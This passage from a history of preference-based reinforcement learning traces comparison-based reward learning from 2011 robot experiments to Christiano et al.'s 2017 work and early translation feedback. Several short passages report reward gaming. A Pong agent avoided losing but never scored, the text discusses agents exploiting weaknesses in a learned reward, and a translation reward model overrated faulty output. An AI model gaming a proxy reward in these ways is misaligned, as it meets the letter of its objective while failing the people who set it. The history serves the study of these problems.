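For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of search without the fitted score, so every decision relied directly on the expert's preferences. That search took 140 policies. The score saved questions because the robot could discard bad policies by itself. Between questions, it tried ten rounds of seven variations, or 70 trial runs that nobody had to watch. When they fitted the score to the network's weights instead of the robot's log, the advantage disappeared.

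The figure of 39 slightly understates the person's work, because ranking 39 policies in a complete order settles 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs and requires remembering the earlier ones.

In the other experiment, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The rule counted the different tiles that either robot explored while they were close to each other. Most policies send the robots off in separate directions, so good examples were rare. Here the method needed about a tenth as many rankings as the search without a score.

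The score did not help on a 4 × 4 grid, where a search that ignored preferences and only looked for new behaviour found an ideal policy after about 20 steps, while preference-based policy learning needed about 30. Grouping the sensor readings more finely makes the number of states grow exponentially, which the researchers considered the method's main limitation.

### Ranking actions instead of behaviours

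The same 2011 conference proceedings contain a second method for reinforcement learning from comparisons, by Weiwei Cheng and colleagues at the German universities of Marburg and Darmstadt. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version published in 2012 by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, uses chess as its motivating example. Chess databases contain many expert comments, such as "??" for a blunder and "!!" for an excellent move. A program can learn from these that one move is better than another, but nobody can say how many points a "!!" is worth.

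Researchers had used reinforcement learning to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated cancer patients, which meant putting numbers on tumour size, side effects and death. They gave a patient's death a reward of −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues later called this number rather arbitrary, and pointed out that the earlier researchers had themselves noticed how strongly such numbers influenced the results.

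Their formal framework replaces numerical rewards with preferences between trajectories, and it can leave some pairs unranked. For example, if one patient ends up with a smaller tumour but worse side effects than another, neither outcome has to be better. Because a policy does not always lead to the same trajectory, the framework compares policies by their chances of producing each one. One policy is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or something better.

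Suppose a patient can die, survive with a small tumour and severe side effects, survive with a large tumour and mild side effects, or survive with a small tumour and mild side effects. The second and third outcomes are not comparable.

| Outcome | Chance under treatment A | Chance under treatment B | This or better, A | This or better, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Small tumour, severe side effects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
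| Large tumour, mild side effects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Small tumour, mild side effects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Treatment A is better, and no one had to decide how bad a death is compared with a headache. But the rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so there may be several best policies and no way to choose between them.

The framework uses preferences between policies to derive preferences between actions, which the program then learns. In each sampled situation, the program simulates what happens after each of two possible actions if the agent then follows its current policy, and compares the resulting trajectories. For each pair of actions, a small classifier learns which one tends to lead to the preferred trajectory. With four possible doses, six classifiers vote on the dose for each new patient.

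Fürnkranz and colleagues first tried this on two standard test problems that have a numerical reward, Mountain Car and balancing a pole. An older method learned only from situations in which one action was clearly the best. In pole balancing with nine actions, 27% of the sampled situations had a clear best action, while 78% had at least one clear preference between two actions. As the researchers added actions, the older method's success rates fell, but those of the method that used every comparison hardly changed. Learning from comparisons can therefore make better use of the same data, even when scores are available.

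They then trained a dosing policy on 1,000 simulated patients over six months of treatment. Among 200 new simulated patients, the death rate was lower under this policy than under any fixed dose or random dosing.

Like COACH but unlike RLHF, this approach doesn't build a reward model. The program must be able to return to the same situation and try another action, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a real patient or a real swarm.

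### Methods that compare policies without a score

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compared policies directly by asking which one more often produces the preferred trajectory. They noted that without a score, these comparisons can form a cycle, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Comparing policies in pairs does not always identify a best one. For example, suppose policy A produces trajectories with scores of 2, 4 or 9, policy B produces 1, 6 or 8, and policy C produces 3, 5 or 7, where higher scores are better and each policy's three outcomes are equally likely. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine, so no policy is the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrowed a solution from the theory of elections and ranked each policy by how many of its rivals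 it beats.

Scores avoid the circle because numbers can always be ordered. All three policies in this example average 5, so a program that averages trajectory scores would rank them equally. Scoring therefore makes the judgements consistent even if the person's preferences are inconsistent.

### Asking a better question

The Paris group next tried to learn more from each answer. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) simplified the person's task to saying whether the latest policy was better than the best one so far. Each answer gives only one bit of information about a policy, so the choice of policy matters a good deal.

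After a few comparisons, many different sets of weights still fit the person's answers. Preference-based policy learning picked one of them and added a bonus for diversity. APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) averaged over the remaining possibilities to find the policy that would leave the robot best off once the person had answered.

Suppose that two sets of weights are still equally plausible, and the best behaviour so far scores 0.6 under both. One candidate scores 0.65 under both. Another scores 1 under the first set and 0 under the second, so its average is only 0.5, and it looks like a bad bet. But if the person turns out to dislike it, the robot can go back to the behaviour worth 0.6. On average the robot would end up with (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 after asking about the second candidate, and with 0.65 after asking about the first. It should therefore show the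 person the second one. In general, APRIL estimates the average, over all weights w that fit the answers so far, of

max(score of the new behaviour under w, score of the best behaviour under w).

There are far too many possible weights to average over, so APRIL fits one set as if the person had said "better" and another as if they had said "worse". It gives more influence to the answer that fits more easily with the person's earlier answers.

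Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. A rule again supplied the judgements in both tests. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy for a simulated cancer patient on its second attempt, and for Mountain Car on its seventh on average. APRIL had no expert to perform the task, but it caught up after 15 "better" or "worse" answers on each one.

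### When the person makes a mistake

When the group tried APRIL on a robot, the judge was a person rather than a rule, and they found that they could not ignore errors caused by the person getting tired or clicking the wrong button. They reported the results in 2013, in two papers that describe nearly the same experiment. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag observed that the two behaviours were sometimes equally unsuitable, so they added "comparable" as a third answer.

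Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, explain how the program allowed for mistakes. It assumes that a person is more likely to be wrong when the two behaviours are close in value. Let z be the true difference between their scores, and δ the difference above which the person is always right. When z lies between −δ and δ, the person prefers the first behaviour with probability

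½ + z / (2δ).

If δ is 0.5 and the first behaviour is better by 0.1, the person says so 60% of the time. If it is better by 0.4, the figure is 90%. Because the program doesn't know δ, it averages over all values up to a fixed maximum. A contradictory answer then makes a set of weights less plausible without ruling it out. (The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues used an older formula for the same purpose.)

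The experiment used a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on, as swarm robots do before they connect to each other. The researchers simplified the task by hand, dividing the camera's view into 16 states by the distance and direction of the lights and giving the robot five actions. After each run of 80 time steps, a person touched the front of the robot for "better" or the back for "worse", then put it back at the starting point.

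In all five training sessions, the robot had learned to reach the target after five answers. In one session, the person's third answer mistakenly favored a run that had spent much less time near the target. The weight for "no lights in sight" rose sharply and the robot went astray, but it recovered after one more answer. The researchers did the judging themselves. The robot already had a table of what each action would do in each state, and five answers would not have been enough if it had also needed to learn how it moves.

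In a simulated grid, Akrour and colleagues found that a program's assumptions about a simulated expert's reliability could affect how many mistakes the expert made. A program that assumed the expert was unreliable learned more slowly from each answer, so it kept showing poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart, and the expert made more mistakes. A program that treated a competent expert as reliable soon had better behaviours to show, and the expert's error rate fell quickly.

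The group then published *Programming by Feedback* in 2014. Its method also estimates how competent the user is, and it needed only a handful of answers to solve some standard benchmark problems.

### Shorter clips, ratings and a reward for every state

Watching a whole run is tiring, and the expert may like or dislike it because of one moment, a problem Akrour and colleagues had mentioned in 2011. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University published a method in which the expert compares two short segments that start from the same situation. Akrour and colleagues noted that this works if the designer can choose starting situations that lead to interesting segments. Comparing whole runs avoids that requirement but makes errors by the expert more likely.

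Wilson and his colleagues' program kept a probability distribution over possible policies instead of learning a score for behaviour. It updated the distribution after every answer and drew new policies to try from it. Each update took a lot of computation, because the program had to run a candidate policy many times to see which of the two segments it resembled more. They tested the program on four simulated benchmark problems, and according to Christiano and colleagues, the answers came from the team's own statistical model rather than from people.

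Other researchers also used a reward model but trained it on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Christian Daniel and colleagues asked a person to rate some of a real robot's attempts at grasping an object. A good grasp is hard to measure reliably, so a model learned the reward from these ratings, and an ordinary learning algorithm trained the robot against it. During training, the program selected attempts for the person to rate, mainly those that would improve the model. The learned reward also worked for a similar grasping task. Apart from the use of ratings, the method was much like RLHF.

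The comparison-based method most similar to RLHF came two years later, in Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They wanted to remove the need for a simulator or any other model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Their program repeats four steps.

1. It fits a reward for every state to the comparisons so far, using much the same constraints as the 2011 method.
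2. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against that reward, with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the previous one.
3. The agent produces ten new trajectories with the improved policy.
4. The expert compares one of the most promising with the best so far.

The limit in the second step resembles the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting point, but Wirth and his co-authors used it to keep the agent trying varied behaviour, so that the expert would have informative trajectories to compare.

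The researchers tried a careful statistical way of fitting the reward and a simple one. The simple version took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 80 to 150 seconds for the other, and did about as well or better on most of the tasks. They concluded that if a program controls the balance between exploring and improving, random variation may be enough, without elaborate methods for choosing what to explore. This is evidence that APRIL's elaborate way of choosing questions may have been unnecessary, though it comes from four small simulated tasks. On the task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, their agent needed a median of 211 steps after 15 rounds of training, while an earlier preference-based method from Darmstadt needed 385.

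### Who answered, and how large the tasks were

Hardly any of these results depended on a person's opinion.

| Work | What the expert judged | What the program learned | Who answered | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Whole runs, ranked | A score for behaviours | A rule | Simulated robots with 8 sensors and 2 motors |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Trajectories following two actions | A ranking of actions | A rule | Pole balancing, Mountain Car, simulated cancer patients |
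| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole runs, against the best so far | A score for behaviours | A rule | Mountain Car, simulated cancer patients |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Pairs of short segments | A distribution over policies | A statistical model | Four simulated benchmarks |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | Whole runs, against the best so far | A score, allowing for errors | The researchers, or a simulated expert | One real robot with 16 states, and a grid of 25 |
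| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Grasps, rated with a number | A reward model | People | A robot that grasps objects |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole runs, against the best so far | A reward for each state | A rule | Grid, bicycle, pendulum, two-jointed arm |

Researchers use rules because they are cheap and because others can repeat the experiment exactly. Rules also make success measurable, since they define the task. But each rule is an implicit reward function. In APRIL's cancer treatment test, the simulated expert added up tumour size and side effects and preferred the smaller sum, the kind of arithmetic that Fürnkranz and his colleagues thought doctors should not have to do. These experiments therefore show that a program can recover a hidden formula from a few comparisons. They are much weaker evidence about tasks for which no formula exists, and those tasks were the reason for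 using comparisons.

The models were also small, which suited the goal of asking one expert very few questions. Most of the scores and rewards were weighted sums, over 16 states for the e-puck and several hundred features in the largest of Wirth's tasks.

### Motives and money, and a field with its own name

All of these researchers wanted to spare people the work of designing a reward. Some were working with swarms, whose individual robots have no obvious task. Others pointed to experts in chess and medicine, who can rank options but can't put numbers on them. Wirth and colleagues mentioned the many hand-tuned terms in rewards for robots. The objection to the −60 for a patient's death is closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, because it is about a number that fails to reflect what people care about. The German group presented it as a problem of medical decision-making and proposed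 a method for learning without such numbers.

Ordinary public science budgets paid for the work. Symbrion, a European Union project on swarm robots, funded Akrour, and a Franco-Japanese programme of the French national research agency paid part of the group's costs. The German Research Foundation funded the teams at Marburg and Darmstadt, and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme also helped fund Wirth's 2016 paper.

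By 2012 the field had a name, "preference-based reinforcement learning", which Fürnkranz and his colleagues used in the title of an article that year. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz presented a preliminary survey at a European machine learning conference, in a workshop on reinforcement learning from generalized feedback subtitled "Beyond Numeric Rewards". In 2014 Busa-Fekete and colleagues called the field "a novel research direction".

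Wirth, Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz published the full survey in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2017, joining the French and German lines of work. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* classifies methods by what the expert compares (actions, states or trajectories) and by what the program learns (a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a utility function that serves as a reward). Comparing trajectories is easiest for the expert but hardest for the algorithm, which has to work out which moments made the difference. In this scheme, RLHF for language models and the 2011 method for swarm robots both compare trajectories and learn a utility function.

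## What did the 2017 paper take over, and what did it add?

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues scored a robot's behaviour with a weighted sum and improved it with a few dozen rankings from one judge. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a similar procedure on agents whose only input was the pixels of a video game, and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

### Three processes at once

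The system has two deep neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side.

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of segments from recent trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
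3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps practising while people answer. This matters because deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice. An Atari agent went through 50 million time steps, more than 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips. The team collected 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips, so people saw 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the total. In TAMER and COACH, by contrast, the agent learned only while the trainer was giving feedback.

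The agent's goal changes during training because the reward model keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that had coped with changing rewards in earlier work. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of random play before the agent started learning, so that an untrained reward model would not push the agent into bad behavior it could not unlearn. They requested comparisons most often early in training and less often as it went on.

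### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these numbers over two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

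If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, then P = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This is equivalent to an Elo gap of about 174 points. As with InstructGPT's reward model, P depends only on the difference between the two totals.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the answers:

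loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln (1 − P)].

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and for a tie both are ½. The program discards comparisons that the person couldn't make. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Either way, training raises the predicted reward of every moment in the chosen clip and lowers it in the other. The correction is about 2.7 times as large when the choice is the unexpected one.

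A single comparison can't show which moment in a clip made the difference, because the formula uses only the sum of each clip's rewards. The network learns which moments matter from many comparisons. If clips in which the ball goes past the paddle keep losing comparisons, whatever else happens in them, the frames showing the miss end up with low rewards.

People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction in the example from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%. The adjustment has a small effect here but a larger one when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the original formula gives a loss of 10, and training changes the reward model a good deal to fit what was probably a slip. With the adjustment, the loss is 3, and the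 answer has almost no effect on the model.

Earlier researchers handled mistakes differently. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used a bell curve in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, so that errors become rarer as the difference grows but never impossible. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues assumed that a person is never wrong once the difference is large enough.

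Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of people's answers, and averaged their rewards. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the experiments used standard test problems that already have a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a reward model could have learned to read it. The original robot simulations end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling is bad, so they removed that signal too. They also dropped a penalty for using too much force, because a person watching a video can't see force.

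Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a rule that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the rule's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because people had been asked to prefer clips in which it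 stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. Using 3,300 answers from a rule, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but got near its level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human answers usually gave similar or slightly worse results. On Qbert the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the ordinary algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the ordinary algorithm rarely overtakes another car by chance and so rarely earns anything.

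The researchers then trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward function, and gave the feedback themselves. After 900 comparisons in less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

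These experiments are better evidence than the earlier ones that people's judgements can train an agent, since real people did much of the judging. But each human result on the standard tasks comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged two of the eight robot tasks. The contractors' instructions also nearly spelled out a reward function. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The backflip is closer to the situation the method is meant for, but the evidence for it is a video.

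The team also removed parts of the system one at a time. Asking all the questions at the start worked badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Single frames were much less informative than clips. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Choosing questions by disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks, which fits what Wirth and colleagues had found a year earlier with much smaller models.

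### What earlier researchers already had

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They described their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviour.

| Part of the method | Who had it already | What changed in 2017 |
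|---|---|---|
| Comparisons instead of scores | Akrour and colleagues, and the Marburg and Darmstadt groups, from 2011 | Very little |
| Short segments | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | The two segments can start from different situations |
| A formula that allows for wrong answers | Bradley and Terry, 1952; Wilson and colleagues, 2012; Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | A fixed 10% of random answers |
| A learned reward that trains a policy | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014; Daniel and colleagues, 2014; Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Deep networks that need no hand-made features |
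| New questions throughout training | Akrour and colleagues, from 2011 | The agent doesn't wait for the answers |
| Choosing informative questions | Akrour and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues, and Daniel and colleagues, 2012 to 2014 | A cruder method, which sometimes did harm |
| Judges without expertise | Thomaz and colleagues, 2006; Knox and Stone, from 2008 | Contractors who judge recorded clips |
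| Tasks | Small grids, pendulums, one or two real robots | Atari games from pixels, robots with many joints |

Nearly every feature in the table has a precedent, but no earlier system had them all. Most of the changes in the last column reduced the human effort needed per hour of practice or made the method less dependent on an engineer's knowledge of the task.

### Why the earlier methods had not scaled

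The most important thing earlier work lacked was reinforcement learning that worked on hard problems. The Paris group could assume that reward was a weighted sum of features because they had chosen the features by hand, for tasks with at most four degrees of freedom. Nobody can write down such features for the pixels of Seaquest, but a deep network can learn its own. A reward model also needs an algorithm that can learn skilled play from its rewards. Researchers at DeepMind first published Atari results from raw pixels in 2013. The two algorithms in the 2017 experiments date from 2015 and 2016, and the team mostly used them with the settings that already worked for ordinary rewards. OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test problems that included the robot tasks, also came out in 2016.

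Deep networks need more data than weighted sums, so the researchers also needed more answers than one patient expert would give. They got them by showing people short clips instead of the whole runs that Akrour and colleagues had used, which let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They tried several lengths and found that with very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what was going on, so they chose the shortest length at which judging time rose in proportion to clip length.

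Wilson and colleagues had already asked for comparisons of short clips in 2012, usually ten steps long, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulation. Both clips in a pair started from the same situation, so a designer had to rule out pointless starting points, such as a bicycle that had already crashed. This is hard for a robot with dozens of joints, because it would never get into almost any of the possible random arrangements of its body. Christiano and colleagues took their clips from whatever situations the agent reached. This makes comparisons messier, since one clip may look better only because the agent was luckier beforehand. They told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and the method still worked.

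Wilson and colleagues also relied on hand-made features, and their method needed many simulated runs to learn from each answer. The 2017 method learned from each answer with an ordinary training step for the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment took about $25 of computing, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, and about $36 of labour, for 5,000 human comparisons at the US minimum wage. A university group could have paid for that, so money would not have kept others from trying the same thing in 2016 or 2017. They would have needed experience with deep reinforcement learning and an interest in human feedback, and few people had both. But interest in related problems was growing. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks, and cited examples from 2016 and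 2017 that learned from demonstrations.

### What the safety motive changed

On the first page, Christiano and colleagues connect their problem to "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which two of them had co-written. In the paper's last sentence, they look ahead to powerful systems that serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

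If this concern had shaped the method, some part of the method should be hard to explain without it, and few parts are. Clips, contractors and the separate reward model all save human time. The researchers said they learned a reward because using human feedback directly would take far too much human time for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They also wrote that their work could be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 theory by Russell and others in which a robot and a person play a game whose goal is to maximize the person's reward. But they made this connection in their discussion of related work and took no part of the algorithm from the theory.

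The best candidate for a contribution from safety research is asking people questions throughout training. Christiano and colleagues said that this stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, and they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they discussed the endless volleys in Pong. Their worry about agents that satisfy the letter of a reward but not its intent clearly affected what they tested and how they explained it. But asking throughout training also improves scores, and Akrour and colleagues had done it in 2011 without that worry.

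The motive may have mattered more for the ambition of the project. Someone worried about future AI has reason to insist that the method work with the most capable learning algorithms available and without any hand-made features, while someone who wants to teach one robot in an afternoon does not. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, made this reasoning explicit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They argued that an alignment method that can't keep up with more capable agents is only a stopgap, and that it must be cheap, or developers will have an incentive to build unaligned agents instead. They also argued that a separate reward model helps safety, because people who understand it know what the agent is trying to achieve.

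That account came later, however, and scale also suited the 2017 paper's other stated aim of using deep reinforcement learning more widely. Researchers with no stated interest in alignment were scaling up imitation at the same time. The evidence suggests that the safety motive led this group to the problem, and perhaps to the demand for scale, but had little effect on the algorithm.

### Deep TAMER

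Two other projects from 2017 used human feedback for different aims. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), Garrett Warnell and two colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory worked with Peter Stone to extend TAMER to a game with pixel input. They chose Atari Bowling, where deep reinforcement learning had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

Deep TAMER learns and acts as the original TAMER did, but its input is far larger. Two frames of the game contain 51,200 numbers, while a trainer gives only about a thousand signals in a session. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

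- Before any person was involved, a network practised compressing frames from random play into 100 numbers and reconstructing the frames from them. During the session, only a small network on top of those 100 numbers had to learn.
- The program stored every signal and trained on old ones again and again, as well as on each new one when it arrived. A signal counted towards everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

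Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine agents finished better than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER, whose linear model learned nothing useful from pixels.

Warnell and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues as the notable earlier case of deep learning from human interaction, but criticise their method for needing a simulator and about ten million steps of practice, which they thought required extremely powerful hardware. The $25 machine makes the hardware complaint look exaggerated, but the complaint about the simulator is fair for a robot in the real world. Their work isn't proof of an independent discovery, because they knew of the other paper. But most of their method comes from the TAMER line, and Knox and Stone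 had suggested a multi-layer network in 2008, so the step to deep learning probably didn't depend on OpenAI and DeepMind.

They wanted non-experts to be able to train agents quickly where demonstrations were impractical, and they did not mention misaligned AI. They even saw it as an advantage that TAMER might be a way of "easily creating agents capable of super-human performance".

Deep TAMER also kept TAMER's reliance on a trainer who watches live and judges actions by their likely consequences. Leike and colleagues later said this leaves the credit assignment problem to the user, and argued that it rarely leads to strongly superhuman performance. Bowling suits the method because anyone can see within seconds whether a throw was good. People couldn't have kept up that rate of feedback for a game that takes 900 hours to learn.

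### Ten questions for a driver

The other project, from Berkeley, used comparisons to learn how a person wants a car to drive. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented it at a robotics conference in July 2017, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They gave much the same reasons for using comparisons as the earlier researchers, with aggressive driving manoeuvres and many-jointed robot arms as their examples.

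Dorsa Sadigh's 2017 dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, defined the reward as a weighted sum of five hand-made features: distance from the edge of the road, staying in lane, speed, heading, and distance from another car. To find the five weights, the program starts by treating all combinations as equally plausible, and each answer makes some of them less so. Before each question, the program designs two trajectories so that either answer would rule out as much as possible of what remains. If every answer cut the possibilities in half, ten answers would leave about one part in a thousand. Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the plausibility of a combination without eliminating it.

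In simulation, this way of choosing questions found the true weights faster than asking questions that the program had not optimised or had picked from a fixed set. Sadigh then asked real people ten questions each and had them rate the resulting driving, which they preferred to driving with altered weights. But the method learned nearly the same weights for most of them, which she attributed to the features and the simulator, so the study didn't show that it could capture individual taste. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for such methods, reports that later researchers found cases where this way of choosing questions fails.

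The group said it built on label ranking, a branch of machine learning about ordering categories. The dissertation models people as approximately maximising a reward, an idea it takes from inverse reinforcement learning. A follow-up paper, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), cites the Paris group's APRIL, so the two lines of work were connected by then. The work was also not completely separate from safety research, since Anca Dragan, one of the four, had co-written the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Christiano and colleagues cited.

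Safety was the main theme of Sadigh's dissertation, in the sense of cars that don't hit people. One chapter deals with what happens when a learned reward is wrong. An autonomous car predicts other drivers by assuming that they maximise a reward it has learned from data. Suppose the true reward differs from the learned one by at most δ for any behaviour. Then a driver who maximises the true reward may choose any behaviour whose learned reward is within 2δ of the highest possible. If the highest learned reward is 10 and δ is 1, the car has to allow for every manoeuvre that scores at least 8, and a program can search those for one that ends in a crash. Christiano and colleagues, who were concerned about much more powerful systems, had no comparable check on their reward model.

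Neither Warnell's group nor Sadigh's combined comparisons with a deep reward model. Sadigh's group had good reason not to, because ten answers can settle five weights, but a driver won't answer the thousands of questions a deep model would need. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues observed that existing algorithms for learning rewards from comparisons in tasks such as driving still focused on weighted sums of features, typically hand-made ones. They improved on this by letting a neural network learn an additional feature. This suggests that roboticists' own problems gave them little reason to hurry toward deep reward models. It isn't evidence that they would never have built one, because by then anyone who wanted one could copy the 2017 paper.

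## How did human feedback reach language models?

Paul Christiano first wrote in 2015 about training AI on people's evaluations. He later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought the idea impractical because human judgements cost so much. After the Atari and robot experiments succeeded, he wanted to try language models, which he considered the most important place to study the method.

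He hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs. These neural networks read text one word at a time and were then common in language research. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, and the first finished project came out only in September 2019.

By then, machine translation researchers had been training programs on ratings for three years, though at first the ratings came from a formula rather than people.

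### Ratings from a formula

Translation programs learn from sentences that people have translated, which are expensive to produce. A website that shows machine translations to millions of visitors can ask them for ratings much more cheaply. In 2016 Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and colleagues in Heidelberg worked out how a program could learn from such ratings. The program translates a sentence, receives a score, and adjusts itself in proportion to the score. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandits in casinos, because the program learns only how good its own translation was. In 2017 Julia Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler extended the approach to neural networks.

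These experiments had no users, so the researchers calculated ratings by comparing the program's translation of each sentence with a human translation they already had. The usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of words the two translations share.

Human ratings are coarser and less consistent than BLEU scores, and they bunch at one end of the scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (July 2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber distorted BLEU scores in these ways, and their program still kept improving. It used an algorithm from 2016 that learns to predict its own score and then makes a translation more likely if it scores better than predicted. Christiano's team had used the same algorithm for its Atari agents.

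### Real customers, and stars that meant nothing

The first test with real users took place at eBay, where Kreutzer was an intern. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from customers of eBay's Spanish site, who could point at a translated product title, see the English original, and give the translation one to five stars. The team had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

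The customers' ratings were nearly worthless. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their scores did not correlate with the customers'. One title for a packet of bean seeds got one star from customers and an average of 4.66 from the experts. Customers may have been rating the picture, the product or their experience of the purchase. The experts did not agree much with each other either, perhaps because most titles are strings of keywords rather than sentences.

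The translation program had a BLEU score of 28.38 before this training. It scored 28.19 after learning from the star ratings, and the same when the team randomly shuffled them.

The team also trained what was in effect a reward model, which predicted the star rating of translations that no customer had rated. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with real ratings, compared with 0.88 for ratings calculated by formula. When the translation program trained using this model, the predicted ratings of its translations went up, but their BLEU score did not change and they needed more editing to correct. The model was overrating translations that had serious faults. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem with summaries two years later.

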